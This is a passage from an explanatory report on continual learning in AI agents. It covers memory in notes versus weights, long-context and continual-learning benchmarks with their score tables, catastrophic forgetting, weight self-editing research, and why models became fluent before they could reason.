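| Updated weights | A changed tendency to write this client's invoices in euros | Until later training overwrites it | Expensive to write, and hard to inspect or undo |

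*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes the trade-offs of storing notes. They persist between conversations, and people can read and correct them. But a stored note can become useless if newer notes always rank above it in a search. Notes can also contradict each other, for example if the client later switches to dollars and the old note stays in the file.

When a lesson is stored in a model's weights, the model does not have to search for it, and the lesson may also help with similar cases. But it is as hard to edit as any other fact in the weights, and nobody can easily set it to expire.

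### Why finding a phrase is easier than using it

The context window looks like the simplest solution, since a model can use anything in it immediately. Developers used to demonstrate long windows with the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model has to retrieve one sentence hidden in a long text. The sentence might be "The special magic number for long-context is 12345", and the question "What is the special magic number for long-context?" This is easy because the question repeats most of the sentence's words. A language model's attention mechanism, which sets how much each earlier token affects the next prediction, can find the sentence by matching those words.

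*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) has 13 harder tasks of four kinds. The first kind hides several needles, or surrounds the right one with near copies. The second makes the model trace a chain of statements, such as "X1 is 12345" and "X2 equals X1", placed in different parts of the text. In the third, the model must find the most common words in a long list. In the fourth, it must answer ordinary reading questions when the relevant passage is mixed with irrelevant ones.

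The chain shows why length hurts more when a task has several steps. If a model finds each link 95% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all five links of a chain only 77% of the time. Counting common words is difficult in another way, because no single sentence contains the answer.

Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 500 examples of each task at each length. Nearly all scored almost perfectly on the simple needle test. Developers claimed context windows of at least 32,000 tokens for all the models, but only about half passed at that length. The pass mark was a modest one, the score of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on texts of 4,000 tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro still passed at 128,000 tokens, the longest length tested, so even in 2024 not every model had this weakness.

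*NoLiMa* (2025) removes the matching words. In one example, the hidden sentence says that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to use a fact stored in its weights, that the opera house is in Dresden, to pick out the right sentence from thousands. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. At that length, 10 of the 12 models scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts.

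*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that models perform worse on longer inputs even when they retrieve everything they need.

These results describe models from 2024 and early 2025. No RULER or NoLiMa scores appear to exist for the leading models of late 2026, so the size of the problem today is unknown. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that performance may drop when a company trains a model on short contexts and then offers it with long ones. If that is the cause, more training on long texts should help.

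LongMemEval comes closer to testing what an assistant needs. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), it tests whether a system can combine facts from separate conversations, track changing facts, and decline to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. A second version covers records of an AI agent's work on websites, including the steps of a procedure and recurring failures. The questions in both versions are about the past, so a system could answer them all correctly and still repeat its old mistakes. Researchers have therefore built other tests to measure improvement.

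### How new training damages old skills

If the context window fills up and notes get lost, the obvious alternative is to train the model on its experience. But a network uses the same weights for many purposes, so training it on something new can erase what it learned before. Researchers first described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989.

Two weights are enough to show the effect. Suppose a tiny network calculates

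output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The model's old task is to answer 2 when both inputs are 1. Its new task is to answer 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0.

| Stage | w₁ | w₂ | Old task (should be 2) | New task (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After learning the old task | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After training on the new task alone | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| After training on both tasks | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

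On the new task the answer is too low by 2. The second input is zero, so w₂ has no effect on the error and training doesn't change it. Training raises w₁ until the new answer is right. But the old task also depends on w₁, so its answer is now wrong. Training doesn't correct this error because the new data includes no examples of the old task.

The last row shows that the network had enough capacity for both tasks, but training found the right weights only when the data included examples of both. Replay, which mixes old material with new, works for the same reason. It becomes laborious when the old task is everything a commercial model can do.

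IBM describes two other kinds of remedy. One makes important weights harder to change. DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation, from 2017, estimates which weights matter most for earlier tasks and slows their updates. In the small network, holding both weights close to 1 would protect the old task but also stop the network from learning the new one. The other adds capacity for new skills. A popular method of this kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares the extra weights to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but cannot turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

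Forgetting is only one reason companies freeze the weights of a deployed model. Transformer points out that a model learning from every user's feedback would also learn from people trying to make it racist. Gabe Goodhart of IBM adds that customers trust a model partly because its behavior doesn't change from day to day. A model that kept learning could behave differently for each customer, and a company could no longer test one version and sell it to everybody.

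### How much does experience help?

A rising score is poor evidence of learning, because later problems may simply be easier. A high score is no better, because a strong model may do well without using its experience at all. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with both difficulties by running each system twice. One run keeps its experience from problem to problem. The other starts afresh every time. The difference in reward is the gain:

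gain = reward with experience − reward without experience

The benchmark, released in June 2026, has 301 problems in six domains. Domain experts checked that the work was realistic and that lessons from early problems would help with later ones.

| Domain | Problems | What a system can learn along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 19 | How one codebase is organised |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels are in use, including those silent at the moment |
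| Disease studies | 20 | How different studies define and code their variables |
| Database questions | 40 | What obscure table and column names mean |
| Poker | 120 | The weaknesses of an opponent with a fixed strategy |
| Sales forecasting | 12 | Growth patterns in particular shops |

Halfway through the database questions, a migration renames the tables and changes the format of some columns, so a system has to notice that some of what it learned earlier no longer applies.

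Rewards in the six domains have different scales, so Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain that the system could have made:

normalised gain = (average reward with experience − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without)

In the database domain, a system may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of them it leaves unused. Suppose a system uses 12 queries on average without experience and 9 with it. Its reward rises from 0.20 to 0.40. If the maximum is 1, the normalised gain is 0.20/0.80, or 25%. A second system that goes from 6 queries to 3 also gains 0.20, but it began closer to the maximum, so its normalised gain is 0.20/0.40, or 50%.

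Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved the best result, 25.4%, using plain history, which keeps the full record of its earlier work in the context window. The table gives normalised gains (%) for all 12 combinations of model and memory method, averaged over the six domains.

| Model | Plain history | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE | Company's own coding harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 18.2 | – | – | 23.9 (Claude Code) |
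| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 7.8 | 20.2 | 8.6 | 14.6 (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 9.4 | – | – | – |

With the notepad, the model writes and revises its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts short memories and looks up the ten most relevant ones at each step. ACE keeps a playbook of lessons and updates it after every problem. A full run with ACE cost $62.80, more than three times as much as plain history with the same model, and gained less than half as much.

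Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats dedicated memory tools, which holds for most of the comparisons but not all. Mem0 tied with plain history on GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with a notepad, although the margins of error overlap. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page uses slightly different totals, which put Mem0 ahead of plain history on GPT-5.4, 22.4% to 18.9%. In late November 2026 the leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems, with no results for GPT-6 Astra or other models released that autumn.

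Gains also varied widely by domain. Claude Code gained 65.1% in sales forecasting and 43.6% on the database questions. The top-ranked system gained little in poker, software engineering or the disease studies, where correlations seemed to mislead it. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback.

The 25.4% figure can't be read as a quarter of what a person would learn, because Snorkel AI is still working on human baselines for some of the tasks. A score of 100% isn't realistic either, because a system has no earlier experience to use on the first problem, which in sales forecasting is one of 12. The experts judged the lessons learnable, but nobody has shown how quickly a good learner would pick them up.

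### Learning the rules of strange workplaces

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares models with humans on 20 text games written for the benchmark, with hidden and sometimes perverse rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard does not. Players get five attempts at each game, or ten at each of the five hardest, and can use what they learned in earlier attempts. The models' weights stay fixed.

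Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, without AI tools or code. The table gives normalised scores, where the best known result in each game is roughly 100. The last column compares late attempts with early ones.

| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
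| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 with no memory of earlier attempts | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people still outscored every model, but the top row combines the winner of each game, chosen from more than 20 people, rather than showing one person's results. The leading models scored far higher than the average student and improved about twice as much. The models in OpenCode, an open coding harness, could also write programs, which helped in games that required exact calculation.

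Claude Opus 5 did not improve when its harness discarded the record between attempts, so the improvement in the other rows came largely from experience. This is good evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn unfamiliar rules from feedback. The choice of harness also affected scores, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol's best attempts averaged 57.0 in OpenCode and 74.3 in OpenAI's Codex.

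The models did not always carry over what they learned from one attempt to the next. In half of the games, the characters, objects or menus change between attempts while the rules stay the same. For comparison, Li and colleagues also ran these games with nothing changing. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per attempt when everything stayed the same and by 2.23 when the surface details changed. Claude Opus 5's rate of improvement fell much less, from 4.10 to 3.51. Weaker systems sometimes remembered that the first dish on the menu had pleased the king, and chose the first dish again after the menu had changed.

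Li and colleagues also compared plain history with methods that condense it. With Kimi K3, plain history gave the best results. With Claude Opus 5, two methods that extract lessons reached higher peak scores (66.1 and 64.8) than plain history (60.9). Averaged over three models, plain history had the highest average score and the most improvement, but Reflexion, which writes a short lesson after each attempt, had the highest peak score.

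Condensing went wrong in one game where the player combines ingredients to make gems. A single attempt to fuse jade with opal produced slag. The plain record would have contained only that failure, but the harness turned it into an instruction never to try any fusion at that level or the next, which ruled out untested combinations.

*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) found a similar balance in August. Agents that kept their earlier work in context did about as well on average as agents that wrote explicit skill notes. The notes helped most with fixed procedures and rigid output formats, but could hinder open-ended work. Weaker models wrote more notes but rarely used them.

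### Five assignments in a row

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, uses longer and more realistic work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks covering 89 occupations. Each task is a series of five assignments, and an agent has to pass each one to reach the next. In one engineering task, the agent first lists which bug fixes affect a company's chip. It then uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to an older design, reviews the chip's security and writes a notice for customers.

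The agents keep their notes and skills from one task to the next, while their weights stay fixed. A second AI agent grades each submission, which must meet all of about 27 criteria. In one run, the agents had a single attempt at each level. In another, an agent that failed was told which broad category of criteria it had missed and could try once more.

The 11 models ran in four harnesses. The table shows each model's better harness, with all figures in percent.

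| Model and harness | Levels cleared, one attempt | Levels cleared, second attempt allowed | All five levels cleared, second attempt allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 42.2 | 47.7 | 23.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 27.0 | 40.2 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Hermes-Agent | 25.3 | 33.7 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 27.8 | 33.2 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 27.8 | 33.2 | 12.5 |
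| Doubao-Seed-Evolving, Hermes-Agent | 20.3 | 30.0 | 12.5 |
| Hy3, Hermes-Agent | 20.3 | 27.3 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Hermes-Agent | 21.8 | 27.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, Hermes-Agent | 25.7 | 26.7 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 20.3 | 25.3 | 8.3 |
| GLM 5.3, Hermes-Agent | 22.5 | 24.0 | 5.0 |

The low figures in the last column don't by themselves show a failure to build on experience, because the ladder would produce such figures anyway. Suppose an agent passes any level it reaches 75% of the time and learns nothing. It would clear all five levels in 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the tasks, and about 46% of levels overall, since the levels it never reaches count as failures. Claude Opus 5's results were 23.3% and 47.7%. Its pass rates for the five levels, counting only tasks in which it reached the level, were 86%, 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%, with no clear trend.

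A steady pass rate could still hide some learning, because later levels have more criteria and draw on earlier results. Separating learning from this added difficulty would take a second run in which the agents lose their notes before each task, as *Continual Learning Exam* recommends. Without that run, the scores measure how often agents complete linked professional assignments but not how much they gain from experience. The second attempt at a level doesn't isolate that gain either, because it combines feedback with an extra chance at the same level.

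Strict grading also lowers the scores. The grading agent agreed with people on 96.9% of individual criteria. If its disagreements were independent, it would match people on all 27 criteria of a typical level only 42% of the time. Real disagreements probably cluster in a few submissions, which would raise that figure, but one wrong mark can still end a ladder.

The notes an agent keeps, and the software that manages them, clearly made a difference. Six of the models ran in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. With a second attempt allowed, they cleared an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw.

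### Attempts to let the weights change

None of those three benchmarks tested a model whose weights change with experience. Such models exist, mostly as research systems far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

One approach is to have a model write its own training data and then train on it. Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL), a system that Adam Zweiger and colleagues presented in June 2025, does this, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Rewriting a fact in different words helps because it is hard for a network to learn the fact in a usable way from a single statement of it, as the reversal curse showed.

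Synapse, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, uses a second language model to write the lessons. Its developers invented events from 2030 to 2035 so that the facts would be new, including elections, a typhoon in Japan and a World Cup victory for Brazil. Synapse turned the events into news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers, then trained open models on these. Inc. Russia reports that Llama 3.1 answered 73.7% of questions about the events correctly, compared with 63.3% using one of the best earlier methods. Gemma 3 reached 79.1%, compared with 53.7%. The advantage was largest on questions that connected several events. Looking the answer up in a database sometimes worked better for exact figures such as wind speeds.

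Google's researchers have changed the network's architecture instead. Their Titans design adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, from November 2025, extends the idea to a series of parts that change at different speeds. Fast parts handle the immediate context, slower ones store lasting patterns, and the deepest layers hardly change, so a new fact can enter a fast part without disturbing much else.

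IBM reports that Hope, a prototype of this design, predicted text and answered common-sense questions better than a standard network. It also beat several rival designs at finding specific details hidden in long texts. These results are from tests of language and recall, and Goodhart judged that they do not resolve the problem of forgetting.

A follow-up from the same group addresses forgetting more directly. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a "sleep" method that Google presented in October 2026. The model holds new information in fast, temporary components while in use, and moves it into fresh parameters during a scheduled offline phase so that new facts do not overwrite old ones. It then generates practice examples that mix different subjects and trains on the best of them.

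In one experiment, a model learned to translate one unfamiliar language after another. Ordinary training made it forget the earlier languages, but with the sleep method it forgot almost nothing. A test of mathematical reasoning used an open model with 8 billion parameters. Google has not put the method into a product.

Weight updates also seem to work better alongside notes than in place of them. Bi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning*, trained small Qwen3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on simulated science experiments, household chores and online shopping. The models improved quickly and then levelled off when they used only notes. With weight updates alone, they became good at the current domain but forgot much of the previous one. The combined system stores a short strategy from every task, trains the model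 to apply such strategies, and replays old examples during training. It learned new tasks and kept old skills better than either method alone.

In November 2026, researchers had models edit weights directly, without training. GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. But GPT-6 Astra was repairing a known fault in a model thousands of times smaller than itself, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*. Two weeks later, according to The Rio Times, a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own weights and raised its accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The gains did not accumulate, because each session began from the original weights. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves.

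Some products on sale do update a model's weights, though in a more conventional way. The start-up Trajectory lets a company connect an open model to its own software, collect feedback on the model's work and retrain the model automatically. Inc. Russia lists the legal AI company Harvey, the finance company Rogo and NVIDIA among Trajectory's customers, and says that people stay in control of the training. Trajectory does not appear to have published measurements of how much the models improve or what they forget. As of December 2026, no leading general assistant appeared to learn from each user's work by updating its weights.

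### Could a long enough context make this unnecessary?

Patel sets out the case for keeping a model's weights fixed after training, then argues against it. Training takes enormous amounts of data, but the developer does this once for billions of conversations. Users need the model to learn quickly within a conversation, and models have been getting better at this. Employers often say that new staff take six months to become worth their salary. If a context window could hold those six months of work, the model could learn the job without any change to its weights.

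Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more modest claim that models could transform the economy without continual learning. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that well-managed memory outside the model can provide continual learning, provided that researchers judge the memory by whether it improves later work rather than by whether it recalls facts.

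The six months would not yet fit in a context window. The longest windows that Transformer mentioned in early 2026 held 1 to 2 million tokens. Six months is about 1,000 working hours, so 2 million tokens would allow 2,000 tokens an hour, or roughly 1,500 words. A person can read ten times that much in an hour, not counting anything else they see or hear. Windows ten times longer would mostly solve this problem for text, and Google tested its sleep method on recall from texts of up to 10 million tokens. But a model also has to use what is in the window, and RULER and NoLiMa found that 2024 models lost this ability well before their windows were full.

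Until context windows are long enough to hold the full record, the harness has to condense it. Plain history did well in *Continual Learning Bench* on sequences of 12 to 120 problems and in *Learn2Play Bench* on ten attempts at a game, but condensed notes did worse in several of the comparisons. The need to condense is the weakest point in the case for context, because the supporting results come from short sequences and a long job would depend on the less reliable method.

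Patel raises a different objection, that a growing record is the wrong kind of memory. People compress what they learn, which helps them see general patterns. The record would also be expensive to keep for every user, and what the model learned with one user wouldn't help the others. Patel estimates that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to serving users, which reveals a model's mistakes but currently does little to correct them. For some jobs, serving users is the only source of practice. A developer can make a thousand copies of a piece of software for a model to experiment on, but cannot rerun an election or a court case.

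Training on experience also condenses it and can draw the same false conclusions from too little evidence, which weakens the point about compression. Someone can find and delete a line in the notes that wrongly forbids every gem fusion, but the same error would be much harder to locate in the weights. Synapse's trouble with wind speeds suggests that exact details belong in a database. The case for weight updates over notes is stronger when a lesson is stable, comes up often and applies to many situations. The small Qwen3 models improved most when they had both notes and weight updates.

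What a model learns with one user doesn't carry over to others, and this is harder to fix with a longer context window. Developers already reduce the problem by retraining on collected feedback and releasing new versions, but each user has to wait for the next release and gets the average of everyone's lessons.

Whether context and notes are enough probably depends on how long the job lasts. They already support real learning in work that takes a few days, but there is no evidence either way for work that takes months, because the benchmarks are too short and nobody appears to have compared them with weight updates on a leading model. In August 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed, and Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. A proper comparison would give the same model months of related work under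 three conditions, with history and notes, with weight updates, and with no memory at all. The gain measure of Asawa and colleagues would suit this test because it applies to any method of learning, and they have asked developers to submit systems that update their weights.

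## Why would training produce fluency before reasoning and memory?

Language models wrote fluently years before they could plan, and they still retain little of what they learn during use. Three features of their design and training could explain this order. Predicting text gives far more practice in some skills than in others, a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and developers can score and repeat some tasks much more easily than others. These explanations are compatible, but they predict different weaknesses.

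### What predicting text rewards

In pretraining, the loss for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training lowers the average loss over all tokens. In the sentence "The keys to the old cabinet were on the kitchen table," a model has a lower loss at "were" if it has learned that the verb agrees with "keys" and not with "cabinet", and a lower loss at "table" if it has learned what kitchens contain. Nearly every word gives some practice in grammar or common knowledge, and the training text has billions of such sentences.

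A short proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even might read, "Let the numbers be 2a + 1 and 2b + 1. Their sum is 2a + 2b + 2, which equals 2(a + b + 1), so it is even." A model can predict much of this from the usual wording of proofs or by copying symbols. The key idea, writing an odd number as 2a + 1, takes up only a few tokens and appears in many textbooks. The model also predicts each step given the correct earlier steps, so pretraining never tests whether it could have produced the whole proof itself.

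Training can reward a correct derivation very weakly. In an invented example, one token in 10,000 is a decisive step in a derivation. Raising the model's probability for those tokens from 20% to 90% lowers the average loss by about 0.00015. Raising its probability for every other token from 50% to 51% lowers the loss by about 0.02, roughly 130 times as much. Yet if a proof needs ten decisive steps, the first change raises the chance of getting them all right from one in ten million to 35%.

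In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found signs that models learn shortcuts when a shortcut is enough to predict the text. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. The models had learned the kind of pattern that gives part of a product without the full multiplication. For example, the product of a number in the thirties and a number in the forties always begins with 1, and the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers.

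Dziri and colleagues also examined the steps the models wrote when multiplying a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size the practice problems did not include. Of the correct answers, 82.3% had at least one wrong step. The researchers suggest that many of the products appeared in the models' training text without the steps. The models might also have calculated some answers internally, without relying on the written steps.

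The training signal does not seem to be the whole problem, because training GPT-3 to predict every correct step did not teach it a general method for multiplication. Dziri and colleagues trained one version on about 1.8 million multiplication problems and another on problems with all the working written out. Both were nearly perfect on problems of the sizes they were trained on and failed on larger ones.

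Reinforcement learning gives a different signal, because it scores answers the model produced itself. GPT-5's large lead over GPT-4.1 on planning tasks fits the training-signal explanation. But reasoning models also write far more before they answer, so the two models differ in the amount of computation as well as in the training signal.

### A fixed amount of work for each token

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of network that passes every token through the same stack of layers. Each layer can draw on all the earlier text at once, but builds only on the results of the layer below. A longer text gives the network more to process in parallel but doesn't add layers.

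This matters for serial problems, in which each step depends on the result of the previous one. Suppose five cups stand in a row and each of 100 instructions names two to swap. The obvious way to find the final order is to make the swaps one after another. A model that answers at once has to fit this work into its layers, but if it writes down the order after each swap, it only has to make one swap at a time, starting from the last order it wrote.

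Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer's computational power increases when it writes out intermediate steps. The increase depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the problem.

| Written steps | For a problem of 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems that suit a fixed number of layers, which excludes tracking the cups through a list of any length |
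| Logarithmic | About 10 | Slightly more at most, but still not whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Linear | About 1,000 | Anything that means tracking a system with a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| Polynomial | A million, if the number is the square of the length | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, including the one-way streets |

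The limits rest on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. They also apply as problems grow without bound, so a developer cannot use them to predict the length at which a particular model will fail. The positive results apply to a slightly idealised transformer and show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested trained models on a problem much like the cups, in which each instruction rearranges things in one of 60 ways. Small transformers that wrote down the running result solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128 instructions. When the researchers erased the written steps before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Models trained to answer directly solved short lists but failed on long ones, and models with more layers could handle longer lists before failing.

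The researchers also erased the written reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, probably because the model could still find the answer among them, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing everything. The models evidently had not worked out the answer before they began to write. But they had learned to rely on writing, so the drop does not rule out that some transformer could solve the problems without writing out its reasoning.

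Some failures have nothing to do with this limit. Dziri and colleagues note that a transformer can in principle solve all three of their tasks, yet GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. Training had not produced a method that worked, even though the model's layers did not rule one out. The number of written steps a model needs can also fall. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can solve problems in fewer steps than GPT-5.6 Sol.

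### Do small errors add up to failure?

Writing out more steps creates more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the answer, it will get a 100-step answer right in about 37% of attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰). For a 500-step answer, the figure is below 1%.

In *Faith and Fate*, accuracy on all three tasks fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew. Dziri and colleagues compared each written step with the correct working and separated new mistakes from correct operations on numbers that were already wrong. New mistakes were usually less common, so the models could often do a single step correctly but were building on earlier errors.

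The researchers also gave a mathematical version of the argument that allows for recovery. In slightly changed notation, with s for the probability of being on the right track,

s after a step = (1 − ε) × s before + c × (1 − s before)

where ε is the chance of going wrong at a step and c is the chance of getting back on track after going wrong. Over many steps, s settles at c/(c + ε). If ε is 1% and recovery never happens, s falls towards zero. If c is 9%, s settles at 90%, however long the task.

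The conclusion therefore depends on c. Dziri and colleagues considered c tiny because a model that applies the next step to a wrong number will reach the right result only by luck. That is reasonable for a model that never checks its earlier steps, but one that checks a product by dividing, or runs its program and reads the error message, does not depend on luck to recover. Recovery is harder when nothing reveals the mistake, or when an action, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

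Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list that assigns each of several common words a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without extended reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, 86% of attempts would still have been correct after 15 turns.

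The error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the conversation. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will continue an error-filled record with more errors. Larger models were no less prone to this, so the simple calculation was too optimistic for models that answer directly.

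The argument was far too pessimistic for reasoning models. Earlier mistakes in the record did not affect them. When the task required many additions in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four without written reasoning, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. If each step independently had a 1% chance of error, the chance of getting through 2,100 would be less than one in a billion. Errors do accumulate, but the argument sets no fixed limit on length, because models can come to make fewer errors and recover from them more often.

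The same formula explains how a small improvement can look like a sudden new ability. If a model can't recover from errors, it has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, where p is its accuracy per step. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, but the model could complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

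### Which skills can a model practise?

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts and a score for each one. *ARC-AGI-3* gives two conditions under which reasoning models can automate work: the base model must know enough about the field, and the field must provide exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Mathematics and programming provide such feedback. A proof checker can confirm or reject every line of a formal proof. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

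In June 2026, Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a task must be "grindable" as well as provide exact feedback. To train a model at programming, a developer can remove a feature from a program, make a thousand identical copies and have a thousand agents try to restore it. Computer use, meaning operating ordinary programs with a mouse and keyboard, is also easy to check, since an order either went through or did not. But a thousand agents cannot practise on Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon would block them. A developer would first have to build a copy of each website, which is laborious.

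Patel thought this was an underrated reason why computer use had progressed much more slowly than programming. Patel's other two reasons were that good material combining images with text is much scarcer in pretraining data, and that video fills the context window quickly.

Scores on computer use were already rising fast when Patel wrote. The usual test is OSWorld, in which an agent receives an instruction, looks at a screen and carries out office tasks on a virtual computer. The table draws on Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l’uomo nei task desktop*, R&D World (2026), OpenAI, Zeeb's *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

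| Listed in (2026) | Version of the test | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | OSWorld-Verified | GPT-5.2 | 47.3% |
| March | OSWorld-Verified | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% |
| June | OSWorld-Verified | GPT-5.5 | 78.7% |
| June | OSWorld-Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% |
| September | OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% |
| September | OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% |
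| November | OSWorld 2.1, partial credit | GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% |
| November | OSWorld 2.1, partial credit | Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% |
| November | OSWorld 2.1, partial credit | Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% |

The best models had passed the human score of 72.4% on OSWorld-Verified three months before Patel's essay. However, that test was fairly easy. Digitalic cites Epoch AI's finding that many tasks take fewer than ten steps and about 15% need only typed commands. Scores from different versions of OSWorld are also not comparable. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 6 to 7 points higher on OSWorld 2.1 than on 2.0, although the models had not changed.

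With partial credit, a model can also score well without finishing its tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 41.7% on OSWorld 2.0 under strict marking, although its safety filters caused some of the failures. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, and Claude Opus 5 achieved 75.7% of them. It and other models made mistakes such as clicking in the wrong place and taking actions unrelated to the subgoal. The misplaced clicks suggest trouble with vision as well as a lack of practice.

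By November, computer use no longer clearly lagged behind programming. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the shortfall from a perfect score shrank by 35% on OSWorld 2.1, a computer-use test, and by 25% on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test. Comparisons between such different tests are rough, but these results don't show the slow progress that Patel described.

This weakens Patel's example more than the explanation. Patel expected computer use to improve quickly once developers could copy applications cheaply, and such copies now exist. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes MacAgentBench, which has 676 tasks on virtual Macs. Each virtual Mac starts in about 30 seconds, and a program scores the result. The OSWorld 2.1 scores also come from tasks that work without the internet, which are the easiest kind to repeat, so they are weak evidence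 of how the same models would do on live websites. The leading developers also don't appear to have published how much their models practised in copied applications.

A better test is whether skills that are hard to score improve more slowly. Pathways AI argued in August 2026 that they do, and that attempts to make reinforcement learning carry over to such work had had little success. OpenAI's comparison of two models released about two months apart gives this view some support.

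| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-6 Astra (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what a compiled program does (SRE-Bench) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
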